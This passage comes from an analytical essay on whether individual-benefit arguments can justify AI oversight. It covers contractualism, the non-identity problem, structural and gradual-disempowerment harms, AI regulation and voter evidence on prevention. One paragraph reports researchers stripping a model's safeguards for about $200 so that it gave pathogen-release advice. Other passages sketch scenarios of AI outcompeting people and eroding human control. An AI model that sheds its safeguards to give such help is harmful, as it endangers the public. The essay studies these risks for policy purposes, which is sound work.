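The same difficulty arises outside AI. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million. A government can either protect the city or treat Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives on average, but contractualism seems to require treating Donald, which Curran admits is hard to accept. Bognar, in *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, argues more generally against using contractualism to weigh deaths against social and economic harm in public health emergencies.

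One of Curran's replies is that governments should justify programmes rather than single projects, because a programme that protects many places from many disasters will almost certainly save somebody eventually. The earlier figures for the testing rule make this hard to apply to AI. If tests cut the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, there is only about a 2.5% chance that they prevent one in 50 years, and it would take about 2,400 years to reach a 70% chance. If tests cut the yearly chance from 2% to 1%, it would take about 120 years. How well Curran's reply applies to AI therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, which is disputed.

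Curran's other reply is that some protection works reliably when it is needed. Earthquake-resistant buildings may stand for decades before they save anyone, but only because earthquakes are rare. Measures aimed at the very distant future, by contrast, usually have a small chance of helping because we cannot control events that far ahead. A test that reliably catches models capable of helping to make a pathogen is like the buildings, while a rule meant to prevent an unknown flaw from causing harm in a thousand years has the small chance of helping that Curran describes.

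Contractualists could also recognize complaints that don't depend on the size of the risk. Curran measures complaints by well-being, but Scanlon lets people object to how a principle treats them. For example, if walking on the grass harms it only when more than 10% of people do it, a rule that lets only a privileged racial group walk there is still disrespectful to everyone else. People living with B could similarly object that a developer is gambling with their lives without their consent. This is a good reason to regulate B, but people living with A have the same complaint, so it doesn't make B worse than A.

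### People whose existence depends on the policy

Suppose a government must decide how quickly AI systems should take over power grids, hospitals and food supply. It can license them at once, which makes life cheaper for everyone now alive, or introduce them over twenty years while engineers look for faults. If it licenses them at once, a hidden flaw will emerge in a century, and people born around then will live to about 60 instead of 85, though their lives will still be well worth living.

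The government's choice also affects who those people are, because it changes where their ancestors work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. After a century, probably nobody born under the fast policy would have existed under the slow one.

Felix is born under the fast policy and dies at 60. He can't say the policy made him worse off, because he would never have existed without it. The people who would have lived to 85 under the slow policy can't complain either, since they never exist. So the fast policy benefits people now alive and gives nobody a complaint about lost well-being, yet choosing it seems wrong. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains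 that the problem conflicts with the idea that bad acts must be bad for someone.

One reply is that the government can violate Felix's rights without making him worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but it still wrongs him. Similarly, Felix might have a right to a minimum level of safety that the government ignored. A critic can answer that Felix would gladly give up that right in exchange for being alive. The right may also be too narrow, because if the flaw shortened people's lives only from 85 to 80 years, Felix would probably be above any plausible minimum, though the slow policy would still seem better. And a claim based on a right doesn't support a justification based on benefit.

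An impersonal reply is that a choice can be bad without being bad for anyone. On this view, a future in which people live to 60 is worse than one in which different people live to 85. The best-known impersonal view is that we should maximise total well-being, whoever has it. This explains what is wrong with the fast policy, but it also implies that a huge population with barely tolerable lives could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

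Parfit proposed changing contractualism so that people could object for impartial reasons. Ana could then reject the fast policy out of concern for whoever will be alive in a century. Scanlon does not allow this, because on his theory people may object only on their own behalf. The drawback is that Parfit's change may turn contractualism into rule consequentialism, the view that the right rules are those with the best results overall.

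A third reply gives future people claims whoever they turn out to be. The philosopher Rahul Kumar has developed a contractualist version. A builder owes a safe staircase to whoever will live in the house, even someone not yet born. Similarly, the government could owe proper care to whoever will depend on the power grid in a century, and Felix could complain as one of those people. Parfit criticised Kumar's approach. It is also awkward because Felix could never have enjoyed the safer grid, so he can complain that the government disregarded people in his position but not that it made him worse off. This is probably the most practical reply for a regulator, since safety rules already protect tenants and passengers whose identities are unknown.

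It doesn't work for extinction, because if AI killed everyone, there would be no future people to have a claim, whoever they might have been. Contractualists can still count the complaints of people alive when the disaster happens, but that brings back the difficulty with system B. An impersonal view can count the loss of all later generations, but its supporters must then explain why it is bad for people never to exist.

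Solving the non-identity problem would not necessarily give future people strong claims. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that their complaints count as much as anyone else's, but still finds them weak, even without discounting, because we can seldom do much to change the distant future predictably. The exceptions are measures we can be fairly confident will work, such as leaving money in trust.

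### When the test still works

On the ex ante reading, a rule passes if the largest net gain it gives any one person exceeds the largest net loss it imposes on any other. This is a sound way to judge AI oversight only if three conditions hold. The same people must exist with or without the rule. The agency must have made reasonable efforts to find out who is most at risk. And the harm must matter only because of what it does to each person's life, so that when many people die together, nothing important is lost beyond what each of them loses.

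The loan rule from the beginning meets these conditions, since an applicant may lose thousands of dollars because of an error, while other borrowers each pay a little more. Protection against fraud meets them too. If 1,000 of 10 million adults would each lose $40,000 to fraud in a year, each adult's risk is worth about $4 a year, and a rule that prevents the fraud passes if it costs each adult less than that. On the ex post reading, the rule could cost each adult much more and still pass, because that cost is compared with a victim's $40,000 loss.

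A rule requiring tests for whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen can also pass. In the earlier example of an epidemic that would kill 1% of the population, the rule just breaks even on the ex ante reading, and the case for it is stronger on the ex post reading. The epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and the tests reduce its chance by 1 in 2,000. The complaint of each person who would die is therefore 100 times as strong as anyone's ex ante complaint. This advantage shrinks as the share of the population killed grows, and it disappears if everyone would die. On either reading, the government must spread the costs widely and compensate people like Daniel, or one person's large loss may defeat the rule.

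A rule against a flaw that will emerge in a century fails the test of individual benefit. Ana and Carla each pay $50 a year and die before the rule could help them. Felix has no complaint about lost well-being if the government does nothing, so the only complaints of that kind are against the rule.

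## Which harms from AI change institutions without giving any one person a claim?

Felix can't complain that his country rushed AI into its power grid, because he wouldn't exist without that decision. Some harms from AI leave even people alive today without a claim. These harms change how an institution works, and the person who suffers often can't name anyone who treated her worse than before.

### One applicant and twenty employers

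Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harm from AI into individual, collective and societal harm according to whose interest is set back. Her examples are face recognition, voter manipulation and automated decisions by public bodies, but hiring software fits the scheme too.

Grace took two years off work to nurse her mother, and an employer's screening software rejects her because of the gap. If the rejection is wrongful, Grace has suffered an individual harm. The software also rejects everyone else who has taken time off to care for a relative, and the sum of their losses is a collective harm, even if none of them have ever met. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, including people who never deal with the software. Ana, who has a secure job, still has an interest in living in a country where nursing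 a parent doesn't end a career.

The damage to the labour market may not show up in any single application. Suppose Grace applies to 20 employers, and each has a 10% chance of offering her a job. If they judge her independently, her chance of at least one offer is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Now suppose all 20 buy the same software and it gives them all the same answer. Each employer is still 10% likely to want her, but her chance of getting any offer at all has fallen to 10%. No employer is less likely to hire her than before. She has lost the chance that one of them would disagree with the others. (Employers whose offers are turned down would look further down the list, which helps her a little, but they would all be looking at the same list.)

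Smuha gives three reasons why people in Grace's position seldom go to court. The first is a knowledge gap, since Grace probably doesn't know that software rejected her, let alone why. The second, which Smuha calls the threshold problem, is that even if Grace finds out, her loss may be too small to be worth pursuing. If a job would pay her $5,000 more than she would otherwise earn, a 10% chance of it is worth $500, which won't pay for much of a lawyer's time. The third, the egocentrism problem, is that people give up their protection for personal gain. Applicants agree to the screening because they want the job, and one who lets the software company keep her data may help it to sort other people who never agreed to anything.

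A sceptic could answer that a society has no interests apart from those of its members. Ana's interest in a fair country, however small, is still her own, and adding up 10 million such interests would give the total without a separate category of societal harm. Smuha claims that societal harm is more than this sum, but her legal argument doesn't depend on that claim. It needs only the weaker premise that courts mostly hear people who have suffered a loss of their own, and Ana has no loss that a court would recognise.

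### When one person's behaviour makes little difference

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), drawing on the study of war and technology in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call a risk structural when changing one person's behaviour would leave it much the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide. Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, where one can usually find somebody, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, who could have prevented the harm by behaving differently.

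One historical example is the First World War. Europe's railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they ran on interlocking timetables, so a state that wanted to mobilise had to do it quickly and completely. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though others dispute it.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made missile submarines much easier to track, a state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so escalate early in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

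Pressure from institutions also affects the technology. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone. It had detected the victim early enough to brake, but Uber's engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They were afraid that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The victim's family could bring a claim for the death, but nobody could bring one for the competition that led the engineers to compromise safety.

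The Uber crash was both an accident and a result of structural pressure, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that these categories overlap. If "structural" means only that structural causes were especially important, the category has vague boundaries. The harm from hiring software is similarly hard to classify. If one of the 20 employers stopped using the software, Grace's chance of an offer would rise only from 10% to 19%. But the company that sells it could restore much more of what she lost by letting each employer set its own criteria. A structural risk may therefore have a culprit, and a regulator should look for one before concluding that the whole market has to change.

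### A series of sensible choices

In the hiring example, Grace at least loses something. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people could keep getting richer while losing control of their own society, without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Voting and boycotts give people some deliberate control over these systems, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work matters more. Even brutal governments in the past needed people to keep them going, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

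Suppose an accounting firm replaces half its staff with AI, saves money, and charges its clients less. Rival firms that still have a person check every decision are now slower and more expensive by comparison, so they do the same. Students respond by training for other work, which is sensible for each of them but leaves fewer people able to do accounting or check it. That gives firms another reason to rely on AI.

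As the same thing happens in other industries, workers lose bargaining power, because a strike achieves little when AI can do their work. Income moves from wages to profits. The government taxes those profits and sends part of the money to residents. Because its revenue no longer depends on their work, it has less reason to care what they want. If people try to use the state to protect their position, companies that profit from AI can spend some of their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

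Invented figures show how this could look like progress. National income is 100, of which 60 goes to workers as wages. Twenty years later, national income is 500. Wages have fallen to 25, but the government pays residents another 75, so their income excluding investment returns has risen from 60 to 100. But they used to earn all of this income by doing work that somebody needed, and now three quarters of it comes from a government that could stop paying.

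Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Every step would pass an individual-benefit test, and a rule that slowed the process would count as a loss under it. In their more extreme scenario, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Everyone would then have a very strong complaint but might no longer be able to act on it.

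Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual route to catastrophe. She argues that smaller harms, of the sort usually discussed under "AI ethics", could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold, whereas writers on existential risk have usually pictured a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system turning on humanity. In her main scenario, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights weaken institutions until society can no longer recover from a shock.

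Many of these smaller harms have victims who could sue, but their claims don't cover the total harm. Suppose a country's courts can handle 1,000 fraud cases a month, and 40 companies each release an AI tool that criminals use for 30 frauds a month. The courts now receive 1,200 cases a month, and the backlog grows until people stop expecting any help from them. Each victim has a claim against a fraudster, but nobody has a claim for the loss of a working court system. Withdrawing any one tool would still leave 1,170 cases a month, more than the courts can handle.

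### A more capable state

The state can also gain power through changes that people welcome. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers what would happen to free countries if AI could match or exceed people at every kind of decision. It uses the "narrow corridor" of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state and society keep each other in check. Outside the corridor is either a "despotic Leviathan", where the state is too strong, or an "absent Leviathan", where it is too weak to govern.

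AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Ana's automatic child benefit illustrates the despotic side, though the example is not theirs. To pay her without an application, the government has to link its records of births, addresses and bank accounts, and Ana gains from every link. But a later government could use the same records to find and punish people who went to a protest, and if software has replaced the officials who used to handle such cases, fewer people could refuse to help. Ana has no complaint when the government links the records, and she may never have one if she stays away from protests, even though she would be living in a less free country.

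On the other hand, companies and private groups might acquire AI so powerful that the state could no longer govern them. A testing agency that understands frontier models would help prevent this. But its powers to inspect and withhold models would also make the state stronger, so a minister who defends testing by citing its effect on institutions has to show that someone can keep the agency in check.

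### How much evidence is there?

All these accounts of lost control are hypothetical. Jedlička, a philosopher, thinks the gradual ones are unlikely to unfold as described, because they assume that technology drives history and society puts up little resistance. He argues that in both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's, feedback only makes matters worse. Yet people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They may even react before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

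Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and culture. This is one way the conflict could go, but it doesn't establish who would win. Jedlička's case for expecting resistance has a similar problem, because the examples of past resistance come from societies that still needed people's work. AI oversight would itself be a form of the resistance he expects, so his argument gives more reason to doubt Kulveit and colleagues' prediction than to do nothing.

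Direct evidence is scarce. A stable labour share supports the claim that economies have depended on workers, but it isn't evidence that this is about to change. A long fall in that share, or a government that drew most of its revenue from AI profits, would be better evidence. Until such evidence appears, a rule defended only by these scenarios would be hard to justify under Klosko's requirement that the benefits obviously outweigh the costs.

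Less dramatic claims about societal harm are also hard to test. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, examines systems that recommend, rank and nudge. The board thinks these systems can gradually change what a population knows, how people think and what they buy, even though each design choice is lawful. It cites research showing that generative AI can produce persuasive misinformation and influence decisions, but acknowledges that systematic measurement of the effects on trade, the report's main subject, remains limited.

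### Regulating risk to society

Legal scholars have proposed dealing with such harms before anyone has a claim. Early debates about AI law were mostly about substitution, such as who is liable when software replaces a driver. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, explains that lawmakers have since turned to risk regulation, in which an expert agency tries to reduce harm across the population. This suits AI because the harms often affect society as a whole, their causes are hard to prove, and some are still only risks. Courts that compensate victims can do little about any of these problems.

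Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) adds an economic reason. Developers have little incentive to pay for safeguards because they are under pressure to outpace their competitors and do not pay for harm that is spread across society. In the court example, each company earns money from its tool while the whole country suffers from the backlog. Kolt wants regulators to try several strategies at once, keep evaluating them, and give more weight to the worst outcomes in cost-benefit analysis. That extra weight would help system B from the earlier comparison, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, count for more than system A. It would also move the analysis further from what each person gains.

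In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue for regulating AI as a technology, from development onward, as well as regulating particular uses such as hiring. They describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a model that had cost Meta about $5 million to train. The model refused to help someone who wanted to release the 1918 influenza virus. After researchers spent about $200 removing its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues admit that getting instructions is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. The experiment still shows why rules for users may come too late, because by then anybody with a copy of the model and a little money can undo the developer's precautions.

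Regulating risk at this level has drawbacks for individuals. Kaminski warns that it usually assumes society will use the technology and only needs to fix its flaws. It also works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, such as a loss of dignity or autonomy. An agency might make hiring software more accurate on average and consider the problem solved, while Grace still has nobody to whom she can explain the two years she spent with her mother. Kaminski thinks good risk regulation can include liability for individual harm and, where necessary, more precautionary rules. Without these, individuals may have little recourse even if the public is protected.

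### Who can use the law?

The EU's AI Act contains rules of both kinds. It classes hiring software as high-risk, and Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation when an organisation uses the output of such a system to make a decision that seriously affects her. Grace could ask what part the software played in her rejection. Article 85 is broader and lets anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act complain to the responsible national authority, even if the breach did her no harm, so Ana could complain too. The authority then decides what to do, and neither article entitles anyone to compensation.

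The Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Under Article 55, they must test these models, assess and reduce the risks to the EU as a whole, and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties, and an independent panel of scientists can alert it to a danger. Article 89 gives a specific right to complain about the developers, but only to firms that build products on the models. If a developer skipped its tests, Carla would have no comparable right.

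The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amending EU regulation postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until 2 December 2027, as Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. The right to an explanation covers the same systems, so it will probably be of little use to Grace before then. In the meantime, EU data protection law gives her some protection by letting people see and correct their data and by limiting decisions that a computer makes with no human involvement.

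Kommerskollegium argues that these laws leave a gap because they respond mainly to illegal content, technical faults and identifiable harm to individuals. When many lawful products together change how people behave, it is difficult to trace the effect to one company or one breach. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties and the EU's Digital Services Act both address some wider effects, but a labour market in which every employer has bought the same assessment of Grace could easily fall outside them.

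American measures on frontier AI also work mainly through developers and public authorities. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act between them provide for audits and incident reports, and the New York law takes effect in January 2027. A report may help officials act on a danger, but it does not by itself give residents a way to respond. The accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary, so even the government cannot enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

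### Duties without rights in North Carolina

Gaikwad and colleagues examined what North Carolina's rules allow residents to do. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them about North Carolina. They used language models to help sort the text, but judged for themselves which provisions were legally binding as of 8 September 2026.

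The main distinction is between a duty that an agency owes to its superiors and a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people whom those systems may affect, but the policy requiring the notice states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency forgets to tell Ben that AI played a part in a decision about him, it has broken its own rules, but Ben can't use them to make it comply.

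The table gives some of the harms that the study covers.

| Harm | What the affected person can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to make a realistic private image of her | Sue for damages and have the image destroyed | In effect |
| A state agency's AI affects her | Nothing under the AI policy, though the agency must notify her | In effect |
| An AI developer has a safety incident | No general right to sue; the developer must tell the attorney general within 72 hours | Proposed |
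| AI contributes to a mistake about her benefits | No new way to complain, but a person should make the final decision | Advisory |
| She has no access to AI, or loses her job to it | No way to complain, but the state plans training and other programmes | Advisory |

The only remedy in effect covers an intentional harm with a named victim. Unequal access to AI, the diffuse harm that council members discussed most, has no named victim and no one who intended it. Gaikwad and colleagues found that the documents became less specific about remedies as responsibility moved from individual offenders and developers to state agencies.

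A person who loses her benefits is easy to identify, and so is the agency that took them away, yet the AI rules give her nothing to invoke. She can still use the ordinary appeal, which leads to a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, but she may not know that AI was involved. Whether the state can identify a victim therefore doesn't fully explain whom it protects. The interviews suggest more practical reasons why the state lists AI systems but gives people no right to sue under the AI rules. The governor can order agencies to list their systems without anyone's approval, whereas a right to sue needs a vote in the legislature. Existing offices can also take on the lists, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal authority. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

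A law can also give individuals rights without letting them sue. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with one that gives consumers rights to notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it. This saves people the cost of going to court, which helps with Smuha's threshold problem, but it leaves them dependent on an official's willingness to act.

Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans could produce "legitimacy before protection". People might trust the government's use of AI, and legislators might think they had dealt with it, before anyone could challenge a decision. The study does not show that this has happened, and the researchers did not interview any residents. They propose checking whether the state meets its own deadlines, including December 2026 for a public feedback system and March 2027 for disclosing AI use in benefits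 decisions. It would be a bad sign if officials cited the roadmap as proof that people were already safe.

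## Do citizens notice and reward protection against harms that do not happen?

The researchers who studied North Carolina feared that a government could win credit for protection it had not yet provided. A government can also protect people well and get no credit for it. If the testing rule makes Ana $100 a year better off, that benefit may help to justify the rule, but it won't lead her to support the rule unless she knows about the benefit.

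### Seeing a benefit and knowing whom to thank

A benefit can earn an authority support only if people notice it, trace it to the policy that produced it, and credit the authority for that policy. The loan rule can meet all three conditions. An applicant who wins her appeal gets the money, knows that a human reviewer changed the decision, and can read in the bank's letter that the law entitled her to a review.

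Successful testing can fail all three. Suppose a developer fixes a dangerous model that failed its tests, and no epidemic follows. Ana notices nothing, because she is as healthy as she expected to be. If someone points out that there has been no epidemic, she can't tell whether the tests were the reason, since perhaps nobody would have misused the model anyway. Even if she believes the fix saved lives, she may thank the developer, or whichever party is in office by then.

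Failure is much easier to notice than successful prevention. If the testers miss a dangerous model and thousands of people die, an inquiry will establish who approved it. So an agency may gain little support from twenty years of good work, then lose most of the support it has within a week of such a failure.

Whether citizens notice and reward prevention affects how legitimate the agency seems and whether politicians have any reason to keep funding the tests. The best evidence comes from natural disasters, climate policy and vaccines, so applying it to AI is an inference.

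### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied how disaster spending affected American presidential elections. They collected data from more than 3,000 counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004, including votes, storm and flood damage, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They divided the spending into relief after a disaster, such as compensating farmers for lost crops, and preparedness beforehand, such as flood control and training for emergency workers. They checked whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when the government had spent more there, allowing for national swings, the damage itself and the party's previous result.

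Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no measurable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Government spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness spending seems to have been an excellent investment. Raising it by 1% over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. The protection also lasts into later cycles, though it wears out and later savings count for less. Healy and Malhotra assume 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which together divide the benefit by about 1.47 each cycle. Over all future cycles, the savings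 add up to about 2.1 times $7.37, or roughly $15 per dollar spent.

The $15 figure is uncertain. The standard error of the estimate implies that a dollar saved between about $1.60 and $13 in a single cycle. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less if governments had already done the most urgent work. But even the low end suggests that voters gave politicians no reason to make an investment that paid for itself.

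Voters ignored preparedness spending even when projects began and ended within one president's term, so they weren't ignoring it just because the benefits arrived after the president had left office. Short memories don't explain it either, since relief from two or three years earlier counted about as much as relief from the year before the election. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but showed no sign of rewarding shared relief such as clearing debris. This is good evidence that personal benefits can win votes after a harm has happened. It doesn't show whether they would make preparedness popular, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

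Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, was a partial exception. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote in those counties changed by 1.9 points more in the party's favour than elsewhere. The programme's unusual visibility may explain the difference, but the counties may also have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle, where people credited it with limiting the damage.

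A disaster somewhere else can also make a danger visible. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67% of voters supported the measure, although most of the money would go to a different part of the state. But attention fades, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of its voters named flood protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which explains some of the fall.

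### Voters who know what was done

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. They point out that election results show what voters reward, which may differ from what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. The preference held after respondents read arguments for relief, and it held in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds.

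Respondents also judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, while others had refused to. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

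People don't always vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention. Voters approved 82% of the 11 that legislatures had put on general-election ballots, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. With only 11 cases, the difference is less than one measure. This suggests that prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to approve, although legislatures may propose it when they expect more support, as California did after Katrina.

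The two studies may differ because people had different information. In real elections, voters had to find out for themselves what a president had spent on flood control. In the survey, the researchers told respondents what the governor had done and that he or she was responsible for it. Gilens and colleagues think missing information may explain why prevention wins so few votes in practice. Newspapers cover floods more than flood walls. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this have little reason to tell voters about prevention.

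This is encouraging for AI oversight, but it does little to show that individual benefit can justify it. Gilens and colleagues think people support prevention mainly to avoid human suffering and spend the nation's money sensibly, and they found that personal experience of disasters made little difference. Their respondents were also rewarding effort, since they weren't told whether the governor's spending had prevented anything. They would have rewarded ineffective spending just as much.

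### Paying people to accept a carbon tax

If people can't see a distant benefit, a government could give them something they can see now. Some economists have proposed doing this for climate change, another long-term risk, by taxing carbon and returning the money to households. Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied Canada and Switzerland, the only two countries that had such rebates at the time.

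In 2019, Canada's federal government began charging C$20 per tonne of carbon in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own. It paid rebates through income tax returns, and about 80% of households received more than they paid. The researchers surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. In July 2019, just after the first rebates, they asked people in two provinces with the federal charge what they had received.

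| | Knew they had received a rebate | Average guess | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 55% | C$149 | C$217 |
| Saskatchewan | 75% | C$268 | C$444 |

More than a tenth of respondents in Alberta and British Columbia believed they had received the rebate, although nobody there had. Support for carbon pricing hardly changed in Ontario and rose by five percentage points in Saskatchewan, to 32%. Most Liberal supporters favoured the policy throughout, and most Conservative supporters opposed it.

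Swiss residents knew even less about their rebate, which Switzerland had paid for over ten years as a discount on health insurance. The discount was worth 5.35 francs a month in 2019. Only 12% of respondents knew that the public got money back from the tax, and 85% did not know about the discount.

Because many people never saw the benefit, the researchers tested whether showing it to them would raise support. They surveyed about 600 people in Ontario and Saskatchewan and showed half of them, chosen at random, a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate. Those people raised their estimates of the rebate, but they didn't become more supportive, and they became more likely to think that they paid more than they got back. This reaction was concentrated among Conservatives. Perhaps seeing the return reminded people of the tax as well as the rebate, though the experiment can't confirm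 that. In Switzerland, a similar exercise raised support for the existing tax by a modest amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but didn't raise support for a higher one. Swiss voters narrowly rejected an increase in 2021.

These experiments tested the effect of telling people about a rebate they were all already entitled to. Receiving a large cheque might have had more effect. Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), a research body at the University of Ottawa, suggested mailing cheques and noted that the government already planned to do so. Canada began paying households directly, four times a year, in July 2022.

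The policy still didn't last. The Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax", and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer charge, effective 1 April. The rebates ended too, after a final payment in April.

One explanation is that people still didn't recognise the payments or know what they were for. Another is that the cost was easier to see, because drivers paid it whenever they bought fuel, the rate had risen to C$80 a tonne, and living costs had gone up sharply for other reasons. Partisan loyalty may have mattered more than either, as the earlier surveys suggest. The government had also weakened its case in 2023 by exempting home heating oil for three years. All these things happened at once, so we can't tell from the repeal which was decisive. Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters, whose cost doesn't appear on fuel receipts. That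 fits the view that the visible cost turned people against the consumer charge, but it could also mean that opponents had concentrated on that charge.

Whatever the explanation, this result is discouraging for anyone trying to win support for a long-term policy with personal benefits. Most households gained money overall, but that wasn't enough to win support, and the minister couldn't make as strong a claim for AI testing.

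### When personal benefit did persuade

People do sometimes respond to personal benefit, for example when deciding about vaccination. Freeman, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of different types of written vaccination information on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, ran a randomised trial with 18,855 UK adults in January and February 2021. All ten groups read a short official statement that the vaccines were safe and effective, and one group read nothing else. Three groups also read about collective benefits, one about personal benefits, one about the seriousness of the pandemic and two about the speed of vaccine development. The remaining two read combinations of these messages.

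Participants then answered seven questions about whether they would get vaccinated, which gave each a hesitancy score from 7 to 35. None of the messages changed the scores of people who were already willing or doubtful. Among the strongly hesitant, who had said they would put off vaccination for as long as possible or never accept it, the personal message lowered the average score by 1.49 points, from 28.53 to 27.04. It lowered the score by about one point more than either a message about not burdening others by falling ill or one about not infecting them.

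Adding the collective message to the personal one made it less effective among strongly hesitant people. Those who read both scored 1.12 points higher on hesitancy than those who read only about personal benefits. It isn't clear why, because the researchers found no sign that the personal message worked by changing people's beliefs about the vaccines. If this result carries over to AI testing, the minister would do better to leave out some of her arguments for it when she talks to opponents.

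The effect was also small. It closed less than a fifth of the gap between the strongly hesitant and the doubtful, and the trial measured what people said they would do, not whether they got vaccinated. The strongly hesitant made up only about 10% of the population. In an earlier survey by the same group, awareness of the collective benefit was the belief most closely associated with accepting a vaccine. So the appeal to personal benefit worked best on a minority who hadn't been persuaded by the usual argument about collective benefit.

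Freeman and colleagues think personal benefit persuaded these people because they were worried about a personal risk, the vaccine's side effects, and wanted a benefit to weigh against it. That argument suits a vaccine well because the person decides whether to have it, remembers the injection, and gets much of the protection herself within weeks. Elena makes no such decision about AI testing. She isn't afraid that the tests will hurt her, and her own choice would hardly change her protection. A better comparison might be an AI tool that she can choose to install to screen her email for fraud, and that can show her the messages it blocked.

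### Impatience or doubt

People may also support a long-term policy less because its benefits come late. They might be impatient and care less about a benefit just because it is in the future, or they might doubt that it will ever arrive. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested these explanations in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), with an experiment that varied when a policy's consequences would occur. Americans gave less weight to delayed benefits, but there was little sign that impatience was the cause. Much of the effect came from uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether later governments would deliver what was promised.

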